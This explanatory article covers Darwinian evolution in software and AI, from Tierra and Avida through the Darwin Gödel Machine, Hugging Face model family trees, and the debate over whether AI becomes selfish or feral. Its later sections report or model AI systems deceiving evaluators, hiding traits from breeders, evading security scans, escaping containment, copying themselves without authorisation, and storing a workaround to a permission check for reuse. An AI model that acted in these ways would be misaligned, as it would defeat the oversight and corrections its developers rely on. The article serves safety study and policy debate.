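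Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), from the same Google group, revised this conclusion in a follow-up, *BFF*. They had developed a way to detect individual self-copiers, whereas the earlier work could detect only takeovers. They counted how many programs each method went through before the first self-copier appeared.

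| Source of programs | Average number before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Programs run in pairs, as in 2024 | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that the paired programs write | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |

With a suitable mix of bytes, random code produces a self-copier sooner than interaction between programs does. This result depends partly on how much programs change at a time, because each random program in the table is entirely new. When Knierim and colleagues changed only one byte in 200 at a time, the mix in the last row took 7.9 million programs to produce a self-copier, more than the paired system. But another mix, which also made it easier for a program to line up with its partner, took only 1.9 million.

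Random change can produce the first self-copying program, but it can't make that program spread. Natural selection begins only when programs overwrite one another, which lets the self-copier multiply by replacing other programs.

Whether self-copiers emerge also depends on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw them emerge in a version of Forth and in code for the Z80, a real microprocessor. They never saw one emerge in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest self-copier they could write in SUBLEQ took 60 bytes, which is probably too long to arise by chance. When they added a handwritten one, however, it often took over.

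These experiments had precedents. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes how John Koza found self-copying programs in the language Lisp by random search, and *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) discusses Andrew Pargellis's 1996 Amoeba system.

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) divided 524,288 random 32-byte Z80 programs into 32 groups and gave each group a polynomial to calculate. Solving it raised a program's chance of being active in a round from 30% to 100%, but the system itself never copied a program. Self-copying programs eventually overwrote programs that solved their task but could not copy themselves.

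The first successful self-copiers used all 32 bytes for copying, and as they spread, the number of solved tasks fell. They were later replaced by more compact ones that used a single Z80 instruction to copy a whole block of memory. This left room for calculation, and the number of solved tasks rose again. The compact type also replaced the first type when there were no tasks, because mutations broke it less often, but the replacement took longer.

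Populations that evolved in isolation on one hard polynomial failed to solve it, even when Cicala and colleagues rewarded partial progress. They succeeded when 5% of pairings used a partner drawn from any of the groups, because solutions to easier tasks could then spread and serve as starting points. The Avida populations rewarded only for EQU lacked such starting points.

### Programs that language models rewrite

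Random errors usually make a program worse. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses language models to write new variants instead. A model rewrites some of the better programs in a population, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). Only correct programs with top scores return to the population, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026).

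Google DeepMind reported that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, and that a faster matrix multiplication routine cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same kind, equals or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

The user still has to describe the problem and provide a first program. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

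The Darwin Gödel Machine applies a similar method to coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and edit software. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one agent and ran 80 rounds, each of which produced one new agent:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents with high test scores and few offspring.
2. The parent examines its own test results, proposes an improvement and edits a copy of its own code.
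3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Versions without self-modification or without the archive did worse. The underlying language model stayed the same, so the gains came from changes to the tools and procedures around it. Zhang and colleagues used the same benchmarks to select agents and to measure progress, which could exaggerate the gains, but they found the improvements also helped with other models and tasks.

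One successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search by how productive an agent's clade is, meaning the agent and its descendants, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). Clade productivity is closer to biological fitness than one agent's test score is. Another successor, the 2026 system Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. It made gains in several domains, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

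### What people choose in each experiment

People built every one of these systems, but they control selection to very different degrees.

| System | What people provide | What decides which programs multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Tierra | First program, error rates, rules for memory and processor time | The programs' own copying and use of one another's code |
| Avida | The same, usually with rewards for chosen tasks | The programs' own copying, which rewards speed up |
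| *Computational Life* | Language and pairing rule | The programs' own copying |
| Cicala and colleagues | Language, pairing rule and tasks | The programs' own copying, with more chances for those that solve tasks |
| AlphaEvolve | Problem, first program and scoring method | Scores |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | First agent, tests and rule for picking parents | Scores and number of earlier offspring |

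In AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, people choose the criterion for selection and software applies it, so both are breeder settings. Experiments with task rewards, such as those in Avida and those by Cicala and colleagues, are mixed cases, because people decide which abilities help but a program must still copy itself. Tierra and *Computational Life* involve no such choice, so they provide the best evidence that natural selection doesn't need biology.

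These experiments do not show that commercial software is under the same kind of selection. A new program in Tierra gets processor time automatically, while an accounting program runs only where someone installs it and pays for the computer. Ray used a simulated machine partly for safety and partly because nearly any random change to ordinary machine code breaks it. Language models reduce this fragility problem because they can write variants that still run, but they don't give a program its own way to get computers.

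### Whether complexity keeps growing

In Ray's longest runs, Tierra favoured neither short nor long programs. Program lengths stayed in the 80s for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions, then jumped to between 400 and 800 within one or two million more. Ray never saw those communities settle at much larger sizes. Two communities died out soon after their most common programs grew to between 700 and 1,400 instructions. At Tierra's usual error rate, a program of 1,000 instructions averages 0.4 to 1 copying errors per offspring, so Ray suspected that few or no programs that long could still breed true. In one run that favoured longer programs, they grew past 23,000 instructions, but a longer program isn't necessarily more capable.

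Some increase in complexity is also likely whenever evolution starts from something very simple. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* raises this possibility for life on Earth, and it also applies to a program that can only copy itself. In Avida, the rewards stop once a program performs all nine functions. Parasites might keep complexity increasing for longer, since hosts and parasites keep changing the conditions for each other. In that paper's Avida experiments, such coevolution produced more complex traits. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw later generations of self-copiers replace earlier ones in Z80 code. But on another processor, the 8080, the self-copiers always seemed to be the same two bytes repeated, and the researchers leave open how much complexity such systems can produce.

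## Whether AI models and other software are under natural selection

Outside such experiments, software spreads mostly because people copy it. Developers download AI models and train new ones from them, and companies replace one model with another. Lewontin's three conditions can hold even when people make these choices, but whether they do depends on what counts as an individual.

### What counts as an individual

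A language model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights can copy them exactly or fine-tune them, which means continuing the training on a narrower set of examples. Developers also give a model written instructions, called a prompt, and an agent may store memories and tools for reuse. Weights, prompts, memories and tools can all have descendants.

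| Unit | How variants arise | How it leaves descendants | What the descendants keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights file | Copies are identical | Downloads and installations | Everything |
| Fine-tuned version | Further training | Developers train new versions from it | Most of the parent's abilities |
| Prompt, memory or tool | People or models rewrite it | New agents reuse it | Whatever nobody has rewritten |
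| Training recipe | Researchers change the data, design or procedure | Later models reuse it | The reused parts |
| Product | Companies add and drop features | New releases and imitations by rivals | Code and popular features |

A weights file, like most computer viruses, is a marginal case of natural selection because copying it produces no new variants. Fine-tuned versions come closest to organisms. bturtel argues in *Darwin's LLMs* that they meet all three conditions for natural selection, since there are many variants, each keeps most of its parent's traits unless the new training overwrites them, and developers choose among them by size, speed and performance.

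Prompts and memories can change much faster than weights. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, describe an agent that revises its own prompt, skills and memory during a single run. These changes happen within one individual, without selection. Selection would begin if people or programs saved the revised states and started new agents from some of them more often than others. The new agents would then inherit what earlier ones had learned, which animals can't do through their genes.

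For recipes and products, the parent is harder to identify. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, counts a model trained from scratch as a descendant if its developers reuse an earlier design or dataset. He gives web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology. Internet Explorer lost its users to Chrome, and Microsoft then built its next browser, Edge, on the technology underlying Chrome. Edge thus came from the same company as Internet Explorer but took much of its code from a competitor. Boudry and Friederich think selection explains less when improvements pass between lineages this freely, because a good feature can spread even if the products that first had it do not.

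Companies are even weaker candidates for natural selection. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* points out that cumulative selection requires both competition between things that replicate and resemblance across many generations. If each spin-off keeps half of what distinguishes its parent firm, only a sixteenth of the original firm's distinctive traits remain after four generations, and most of the effect of earlier selection has disappeared.

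### Family trees on Hugging Face

The largest body of evidence on inheritance among AI models comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected records of 1.86 million models. Many records name the model's parent, so the team could draw family trees. One tree starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 147 models in five generations. IBM's model had 18 direct offspring. Thirteen were quantizations, copies with the weights rounded off to save memory, and none had offspring. The other five were fine-tuned versions. Two of them had offspring, one many more than the other.

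To measure inheritance, the team treated each model's metadata, a short record of its licence, languages, task and other details, as its DNA. They turned each record into a list of terms, gave rare terms more weight, and calculated how closely two models' lists matched. They compared only fine-tuned models with a single parent. Models in the same family were much more alike than models picked at random, and the resemblance weakened as more generations separated them.

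Siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which doesn't fit ordinary heredity. Suppose a parent has ten traits and each of its offspring changes one at random. Each offspring then shares nine traits with the parent, but two siblings usually share only eight, because each has changed a different trait. If all the offspring make the same change, they still share nine traits with the parent but share all ten with each other. Within a family, siblings can agree with each other on a trait more often than with their parent only if most of them have changed it, largely in the same way.

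The team found such shared directions in several traits:

- The licence changed in 15% of cases, typically from a restrictive one written by a company to one that allows almost any use. A single ranking of the 20 commonest licences gives the direction of 84% of the changes, where random changes would allow only about half.
- The task changed in 23% of cases, and 95% of these changes followed a single ranking.
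- Fine-tuned models listed fewer languages than their parents, and most often kept or added English.
- The model card, a description written for users, was on average about half as long as the parent's. About 30% of the derived models' cards contained a phrase such as "automatically generated".

The last item suggests a mundane explanation for part of the sibling effect. If many developers use the same fine-tuning software and it fills in the same text for them, their models will have similar metadata. Metadata is also an indirect measure of what a model inherits. Two models with almost the same weights can have very different descriptions, and the study did not compare weights or behaviour.

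Laufer and colleagues see the trends as responses to environmental pressures, such as demand for English-language products, but such pressures aren't necessarily selection. The study counted changes between a model and its offspring, which belong to the second term of the Price equation. The move toward permissive licences would look the same if every model had the same number of offspring. Selection on licences would mean that models with permissive licences have more offspring than others, and we can't tell that from counts of changed licences.

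The trees are also shallow. Over five generations, a 1% advantage raises a variant's odds by only 5%. Selection among these models can matter only where some variants do far better than others, as they did in the Granite family. Small improvements have not had time to add up as they do in bacteria.

### From competition to selfish AI

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, accepts that people currently choose which models to build and copy. He argues that competition will weaken their control over what they get. His argument has five premises:

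1. Many different AI agents will exist at the same time.
2. New agents will resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, modify or imitate whatever works.
3. Some agents will spread more than others.
4. Competition between companies and between countries will make people adopt the most effective agents and supervise them less.
5. Under these conditions, agents that promote their own spread at the expense of people will outdo agents that don't.

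He concludes that the most influential agents will be selfish and that humans may lose control to them. He thinks a few careful developers can't prevent this, because others will build less scrupulous agents that outcompete theirs.

The first three premises restate Lewontin's conditions. Hendrycks defends the first by arguing that AI will probably improve gradually and in many places, and that armies, firms and private users will want agents suited to different jobs. He supports the fourth with the history of AI. In 1997 the chess program Deep Blue followed rules that its engineers could inspect. Its successors learned for themselves and played better, but nobody could inspect their reasoning in the same way. Developers accepted this because the new methods worked. He expects managers to do the same, checking an agent's decisions at first and dropping the checks after months without a mistake.

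The fifth premise is the hardest to establish. In one example, Hendrycks compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught. The second has more options, so it will sometimes earn more. In another example, one AI system is easy to switch off, while a second is so entangled in a company's daily work that removing it would be costly. Suppose companies remove 20% of the first kind each year and 10% of the second. After ten years, 11% of the first kind and 35% of the second are still running, even though no manager wanted systems that are hard to remove and no system tried to be hard to remove.

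Hendrycks calls an agent "selfish" if it behaves in ways that spread its own information, often harming others, whether or not it intends anything. Male lions are selfish in this sense when they kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. In his view, an AI that takes over someone's job is often behaving selfishly too. Humans restrain selfishness partly because they need one another, but he expects AI agents to need people less and less.

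This definition of selfishness is so broad that it supports a weaker conclusion than the one people usually remember. In an appendix, Hendrycks says that selfishness does not entail seeking power or preserving oneself, since an agent may spread its information better by giving resources to similar agents. The premises could therefore all be true of AI products that spread because they are cheap and pleasant to use. Whether selection favours deceit and the pursuit of power depends on what the environment rewards. The direction of selection is therefore in question even when the three conditions hold, although Hendrycks says that only its intensity is.

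### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, which selective breeding also meets. He then predicts that AI will be selfish based on what happens in the wild, where no one chooses which organisms reproduce.

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. Cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most of them choose their own mates. A population that escapes human control and breeds on its own is feral. Dog breeders, by contrast, have kept aggressive dogs from reproducing for many generations, so meekness spread and selfishness toward people was a disadvantage. AI models are in a similar position, according to Boudry and Friederich. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build it, not because GPT-4 outbred other models. Developers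 who notice deceit or power-seeking in a model have reason to train it away or discard the model.

Boudry and Friederich stress that domestication doesn't guarantee safety. Some breeders wanted fighting dogs, and an army may want lethal AI, but in both cases people choose the trait. Selection for an AI's own survival, against its makers' wishes, would require copying that they don't control.

Hendrycks anticipated part of this argument. He argues that a breeder who removes selfish traits may end up with a less competitive agent, and that other breeders will then supply the market. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition sometimes rewards safety. Airlines became much safer while competing for passengers, partly because of regulation and partly because passengers avoid airlines that crash. Security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped bankrupt Pan Am. Boudry and Friederich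 concede that, unlike aircraft, AI has so many uses that regulators can't list all the ways it might fail, and that its makers don't understand its inner workings. But they reply that breeders didn't understand genes either, and that when breeding went wrong, it produced problems such as poisonous potatoes rather than selfish ones.

The airline comparison works best for failures that customers can see. A crash is public within hours, whereas a user who prefers a flattering answer may never learn that it was wrong. Hendrycks notes that training on human approval rewards a model for saying what people believe, even when they are mistaken. The people selecting models then spread a trait they would reject if they noticed it. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for cases between deliberate breeding and selection in the wild, in which people change a breed without planning to, by keeping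 the animals they like. The AI system that is costly to remove is also an example of unconscious selection.

Unconscious selection is the strongest support for Hendrycks's view. The domestication argument doesn't fully rebut it, though it does limit which traits such selection can produce. If people keep choosing flattering models, models will become more flattering, but this won't produce models that fight for their own survival unless that trait also makes people keep or copy them.

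A cleverer AI might recognise the breeder's criteria and hide traits that the breeder would reject. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish agent could do this, but point out that it would have to be selfish already. Natural selection would have produced this hidden selfishness only if it had built up over many generations without the breeder noticing and selecting against it. AI could also become deceptive in some other way, which would be no less dangerous.

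### Breeder and ecosystem settings

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning in the journal PNAS about evolvable AI, which they define as AI that can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish two settings. In a breeder setting, people set the criteria and control which variants reproduce. In an ecosystem setting, variants spread in an open environment according to how successfully they are copied. This is nearly the same as the distinction between domesticated and feral. Tierra, with its parasites, is one of their examples of the ecosystem setting.

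They disagree with Boudry and Friederich about how stable the breeder setting is. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research (Szathmáry's institute), farmers bred animals for traits that had no bearing on control, such as milk yield. AI developers breed for intelligence, which could help a system deceive its breeders or escape from them. The breeders' success could therefore turn a breeder setting into an ecosystem setting.

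Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have surpassed every grandmaster without becoming any harder to control. He argues that intelligence brings no wish to escape unless someone programs one in or thousands of generations of blind selection produce it. The chess example shows that software can gain skill and remain just as easy to control, but a chess program can act only on a chessboard. Companies are selecting AI agents for skill at writing software and using computers, which an escape would also require. Greater ability makes escape easier for any agent that has a reason to try, whatever the reason is.

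A second argument is that once a program has escaped, any imperfect attempt to control its reproduction selects for the variants that evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose one copy in 1,000 of an escaped program can sometimes hide from security scans. Each scan deletes 99% of the ordinary copies and 90% of the hiding ones, and the survivors then multiply until the population recovers. The ratio of hiding copies to ordinary ones rises tenfold with each scan, so after three scans about half the population can hide. This happens only if copies pass on the ability to hide and some of them survive every scan.

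The program wouldn't need to be very intelligent. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point to the rabies virus, which manipulates the behaviour of mammals without a brain. They therefore think the ability to evolve may be a more important threshold than human-level intelligence. They also expect AI to evolve faster than organisms, because it can inherit acquired traits and make designed improvements.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's third argument is that nobody controls the breeding as a whole, so they think it looks more like ecology than husbandry. Once a company publishes a model's weights, hobbyists and competitors can modify and copy them. Even if the company selected for obedience, a social media platform may favour versions that hold users' attention, and criminals may favour versions that get past filters.

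Boudry objects that selection by many breeders is still breeding. Thousands of medieval farmers, each following their own preferences, produced the old crop varieties, and dog owners bred in so many directions that no single type of dog took over. Diverse preferences should make it less likely that all AI converges on one selfish type. This argument is persuasive where preferences differ, but less so where many breeders want the same thing, as platforms that compete for attention do. Laufer and colleagues found thousands of independent developers changing their models in the same directions, so having many breeders doesn't guarantee variety.

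The Darwin Gödel Machine is a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see it as moving closer to an ecosystem setting, while Boudry classes it as breeding because people chose its tests. But no person looks at each new agent before it reproduces. People can keep control of the selection criterion without supervising individual cases, but this increases the risk that a trait will go unnoticed.

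### The exchange of July 2026

In a short PNAS commentary, Boudry accepted that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but thought Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close it is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), published with the commentary, they responded that nobody can predict with confidence when such a threat would arise, and that uncertainty is no reason to wait when the worst outcome might be the collapse of society.

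Their strongest specific point is that breeders of complex AI can judge only its behaviour, and tests of behaviour easily miss rare failures. If a model fails catastrophically once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 tests have a 90% chance of missing the problem, but a million uses a day would produce about ten failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that the point is probably true and that judging only by behaviour carries risks. He adds, as he and Friederich had argued before, that plant and animal breeders worked this way for thousands of years. But those breeders' mistakes stayed in one field or kennel, while a company can put the same model on millions of computers within a day.

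The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say that it can arise from training as well as from evolution, and that it gives AI systems leverage over people. Boudry answers that current models only appear to deceive. In biology, a deceiver gains something even if it has no intentions. For example, a moth's genes become more common if the false eyes on its wings fool predators. Boudry sees no such gain for a language model, whose spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone.

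He draws on the engineer Eric Drexler, whose *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* describes how the two kinds of selection differ. Every ancestor of every organism alive today survived long enough to copy its DNA. An organism that failed to maintain itself passed nothing on, so self-preservation came before every other ability. When developers build AI, selection acts on parameters (weights), designs and training procedures, and keeps whatever performs the chosen tasks well. Whole systems don't have to struggle to survive. A running copy of a model can end after a single answer, and the model's weights remain on file whether or not the copy resisted ending.

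This explains why training needn't produce an instinct for survival, and why the choice of unit affects which traits to expect. But deception could still bring an advantage. If people give higher ratings to a model that misleads them, training will keep the parameters that made it do so, and the company may release that version instead of another. The parameters then spread because the deception worked. Boudry's claim that nothing about a model's propagation depends on deceiving people is therefore too strong, though it still matters, as he replies, that companies retrain models they catch deceiving people. Drexler's point also applies best during development. An agent that a company keeps running for months, with its own memories, is more like a whole system whose survival matters, because the company may later start new agents from its saved state.

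By the end of the exchange, the two positions were closer than the titles suggest. Müller and colleagues conceded that the self-copying seen so far was "not yet a consequence of evolution" and that evolvable AI may be only at an early stage. Boudry thought it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, through accident or malice. He expected a long contest with no permanent winner, like the one between computer viruses and security firms, and he supported a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. They still disagreed about how near an ecosystem setting is and how bad it would be.

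### How things stood in late 2026

As of October 2026, no AI population was publicly known to sustain itself without people choosing to copy it. AI systems had copied themselves without authorisation in tests, and some AI agents escaped their containment environments during 2026, but none of these cases is known to have started a lasting population. Ordinary malware comes closer, because worms and viruses have spread against computer owners' wishes since the 1980s and some alter their own code to avoid detection, but people still write most new kinds.

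Rana and Singh propose asking of any AI system whether it can become a lineage. They would check for five properties:

- it can make new copies of itself without help;
- its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in the copies;
- something changes them, such as rewriting or fine-tuning;
- some versions do better than others, on tests, in the market or at avoiding removal;
- it has access to resources such as browsers and cloud computers.

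Many agents in ordinary use have some of the last four properties. A coding agent may keep notes, revise its own instructions, compete with other products and work on rented computers. People normally supply the first property by deciding when to start another agent and paying for its computer.

Even a population of agents with all five would last only if each copy made at least one more, on average, before someone deleted it. If the average is 0.5, an escaped agent leads to one further copy across all later generations, and then its line usually ends. If the average is 0.9, it leads to nine, and each is another chance for a variant to appear that copies itself better. A variant that averages more than one could then grow in number without further help. Investigators can therefore learn from an escape that dies out if they record how many copies the agent made and whether the later ones differed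 from the first.

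## What changes when new variants are designed

In textbook accounts of natural selection, variation is blind, meaning that mutations arise whether or not they would help the organism. Software seldom changes this way. A programmer rewrites a routine because it is slow, and a language model asked to improve an agent edits the part that failed. This is directed variation, since the new variants are designed to meet a goal rather than produced by random error. One might conclude that Darwin's theory doesn't apply to software, because design produces the adaptations that selection produces in nature.

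The Price equation divides the change in a trait's average into selection and transmission, which helps to show where this reasoning goes wrong. Suppose two coding agents score 40 on a test and two others score 60. Developers base one new agent on each of the weaker two and three on each of the stronger two. If the new agents were exact copies, the average would rise from 50 to 55. If the developers also make every new agent 4 points better than its parent, the average rises to 59, with 5 points of the increase coming from selection and 4 from design. *Price's equation made clear* explains that the equation follows from definitions rather than physical laws, so it holds wherever the new variants come from.

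Design can also offset selection. If users prefer flattering models but developers train each new version to flatter less than its parent, average flattery may stay the same. Selection for flattery continues, though, so the average will start to rise if developers train against it less.

Selection is harder to recognise when new variants are designed. Among genes, the transmission term is usually close to zero, because cells copy DNA faithfully and mutations are random with respect to their usefulness. A long trend in one direction is therefore good evidence of selection. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) shows that the same inference fails for culture. Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, each learning from five singers in the previous generation. In one simulation, singers with simpler songs attracted more learners. In another,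 learners chose their teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more obvious. In a third, singers with complicated songs attracted more learners, but the learners simplified the songs enough to outweigh this preference. Songs became simpler at almost the same rate in all three, although there was no selection in the second and selection favoured complicated songs in the third.

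A program may work well mostly because someone designed it well, so steady improvement in AI models from one release to the next isn't evidence of selection. But designers deliberately change only the traits they are thinking about. Selection may account for most of the change in a trait that nobody aims at or notices, such as how hard a program is to remove.

### Inheriting what an earlier version learned

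Digital lineages can also acquire traits through use, because new agents can start from the prompts, skills and memories that earlier agents saved. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes two coding agents that both find a way around a permission check. One finishes its task and saves nothing, while the other stores the workaround as a reusable skill, gets a high score and uses the skill again. If developers later train a model on records of that work, the model may learn the workaround too.

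In the Price equation, the agent's discovery belongs to the transmission term, and selection can act on the skill afterwards. Suppose one agent in 100 has stored the workaround, and because it scores well, people start twice as many new agents from it as from each of the others. If the new agents inherit the skill, the ratio of agents with it to agents without it doubles every round. After seven rounds the ratio has risen from 1/99 to 128/99, so more than half of all agents have the skill.

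An agent may also store a strategy without the conditions that made it safe. Deleting the original record won't fix later versions that have already learned from it. Gong and colleagues cite experiments in which a model picked up a trait from data generated by another model, even though the trait was not explicit in the data. They also warn that a fault shared by several descendants doesn't prove inheritance, since each could have learned it independently. To determine whether the fault was inherited, investigators need records of descent and separate tests of each descendant.

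### Harris's model

In April 2026 Kenneth Harris published a mathematical model of what might happen when AI systems design their own successors. It has four parts:

1. Every possible program has a place on a tree. The first program is the root, and the successors that a program might design branch off from it. The branches run one way, so a line never returns to an earlier place. Even an exact copy counts as a new program.
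2. Each program designs its successors with certain probabilities. Q_mn is the probability that a successor of program n will be program m, and for each n these probabilities add up to 1.
3. People decide how many successors each program gets, by allocating computing resources. This number is the program's fitness, f_n.
4. The abundance of program m at the next step is therefore Q_mn × f_n × the present abundance of its parent, n.

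For all programs at once, this gives

y(t + 1) = QF y(t)

where y(t) lists the abundance of every program at step t, Q is the table of design probabilities and F is a table with the fitnesses along its diagonal. The one-way tree is the main departure from biology, where a mutation can later reverse itself and random changes can lead back to an earlier gene sequence.

Suppose the first program has a fitness of 2 and designs type A half the time and type B half the time, so it leaves 2 × ½ = 1 of each. Type A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.1. Type B and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. Type A might be an agent that passes tests because its code is full of special cases, which make the code hard to improve, even for the agent itself.

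| Steps | A's line | B's line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3.63 | 3.38 |
| 4 | 3.99 | 5.06 |
| 10 | 7.07 | 57.7 |

A's line is larger for the first three steps, but B's line overtakes it at the fourth and is about eight times as large after ten. An observer who stopped after two steps would have wrongly concluded that A's line would end up larger.

### The lineage exponent

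Harris measures long-run success with what he calls the lineage exponent. Start with one unit of a program and let Z(s) be the total abundance of its line after s steps. The lineage exponent is

g = lim Z(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

A type's exponent is the constant factor per step that would give the same growth in the long run. For type B it is 1.5. For type A, Z(s)^(1/s) is 1.22 after ten steps and 1.11 after 100, and it approaches 1.1. Type A's own fitness of 3 does not affect its exponent. The same difference between a program's success and its lineage's underlies the survival of the flattest in Avida, where slow copiers won because more of their offspring worked.

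Harris proves that the exponent of a program's descendant can't be higher than the program's own. This is because a program's line includes the lines of all its descendants, so in the long run it must grow at least as fast as any of them. He also proves that if a program's exponent is lower than the first program's, its line's share of the population shrinks towards zero.

One of his examples shows how severe this can be. The first program has a fitness of 1, and each program designs one better and one worse successor with equal probability. The change in fitness is ½ at the first step, ¼ at the second, ⅛ at the third and so on. A line that improves every time approaches a fitness of 2. A line that gets worse at the first step falls to ½ and can then only approach 1, even if it improves at every later step, so its share vanishes. This result depends on the shrinking steps, since a line that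 could still make large improvements might recover.

The exponent doesn't always exist. If a line's fitness alternates between 1 and 2 in blocks that get longer very quickly, its average growth never converges, so Harris has to use upper and lower limits.

The closest real comparison comes from self-modifying coding agents. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) found that an agent's own test results were a poor guide to its descendants' performance. The measures that two earlier systems used to choose parents correlated at only 0.27 to 0.44 with the later success of an agent's line. Wang and colleagues instead pooled the results of each agent and all its descendants so far. If an agent passes 4 of 10 tests and its descendants pass 24 of 30, its pooled score is 28/40, or 70%. A rival that passes 6 of 10, but whose descendants pass only 12 of 30, scores 45%. The pooled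 scores correlated with later success at 0.78 and 0.63 on two benchmarks.

Some of that advantage is unsurprising, because the pooled score already includes results from descendants. The pooled score also measures how well a line performs, while the lineage exponent measures how fast it multiplies. But the low correlations for single agents suggest that something like type A occurs in practice. Cambridge MLSys' *Who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes another system that uses the pooled score, because an edit can make an agent better at improving itself without immediately raising its test results.

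### When fitness rises

Fitness does not necessarily rise in Harris's model. People can give more resources to the best programs available, but if every program designs a slightly worse successor, the best available program keeps getting worse and the decline cannot be reversed. Whether fitness rises depends on what the programs preserve, and Harris considers two conditions.

The weaker condition, η-preservation, requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. The population's long-run growth factor per step is then at least η times the highest reachable fitness. If η is 0.1 and the highest reachable fitness is 2, the guaranteed factor is only 0.2, so the population could still shrink. Average fitness can also keep going up and down.

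The stronger condition, η-locking, requires every program to have at least a probability η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness as the original and only ever produces more locked copies. If fitness has an upper limit, average fitness then approaches the highest value that any program on the tree can reach, and nearly all programs end up close to it. With a limit of 2 and η at 0.1, locked copies near the limit multiply by almost 2 at every step. Unlocked programs multiply by at most 1.8, because at least a tenth of their offspring are locked, so the locked copies take over. A better program may still exist that no line of designs from the first program leads to.

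Without an upper limit on fitness, even η-locking doesn't make low fitness rare. A new program can be so successful that it outnumbers every earlier locked copy, while most of its own successors fail. Even when high fitness spreads, it doesn't guarantee safety. Harris notes that making badly designed programs rare might not be enough if a single one could cause a catastrophe.

### Selection for deception

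Harris then divides fitness into two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate the program. He assumes that the parts add together and that programs inherit them independently. With η-locking and limited fitness, both parts approach the highest values they can reach.

For example, suppose capability can add at most 2 to a program's fitness and deception at most 0.5. Once programs reach full capability, the honest ones multiply by 2 at each step and the most deceptive by 2.5. If the two kinds start in equal numbers, honest programs make up about 10% of the population after ten steps. The evaluators are still getting the most capable programs, so they may see little sign that anything is wrong.

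This follows only if deception increases fitness. Boudry and Friederich's domestication argument, that breeders discard the deceptive models they notice, implies that deception may reduce it. If evaluators catch deception often enough, honesty has the highest fitness, and the same mathematics predicts selection for honest programs. We can't learn from the mathematical model how often evaluators succeed.

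Harris suggests that automatic tests without human judgement could remove the selection for deceiving people, though programs might still find ways to score well without doing the task properly. When another AI model does the scoring, the test can also be biased. Gong and colleagues cite studies in which such judges favoured answers for their style or position, and warn that a judge trained on previously selected answers can reinforce its own blind spots. Keeping the test secret may help. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) mentions a system, AIDE², that keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation.

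### How far AI systems design their successors

The model assumes that AI systems design the new variants, and the best evidence on whether they do comes from the companies that build these systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so outsiders need evidence from inside the laboratories.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models do. The scale, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90%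 of the work was at AL3 or above, and Anthropic measured none at AL5.

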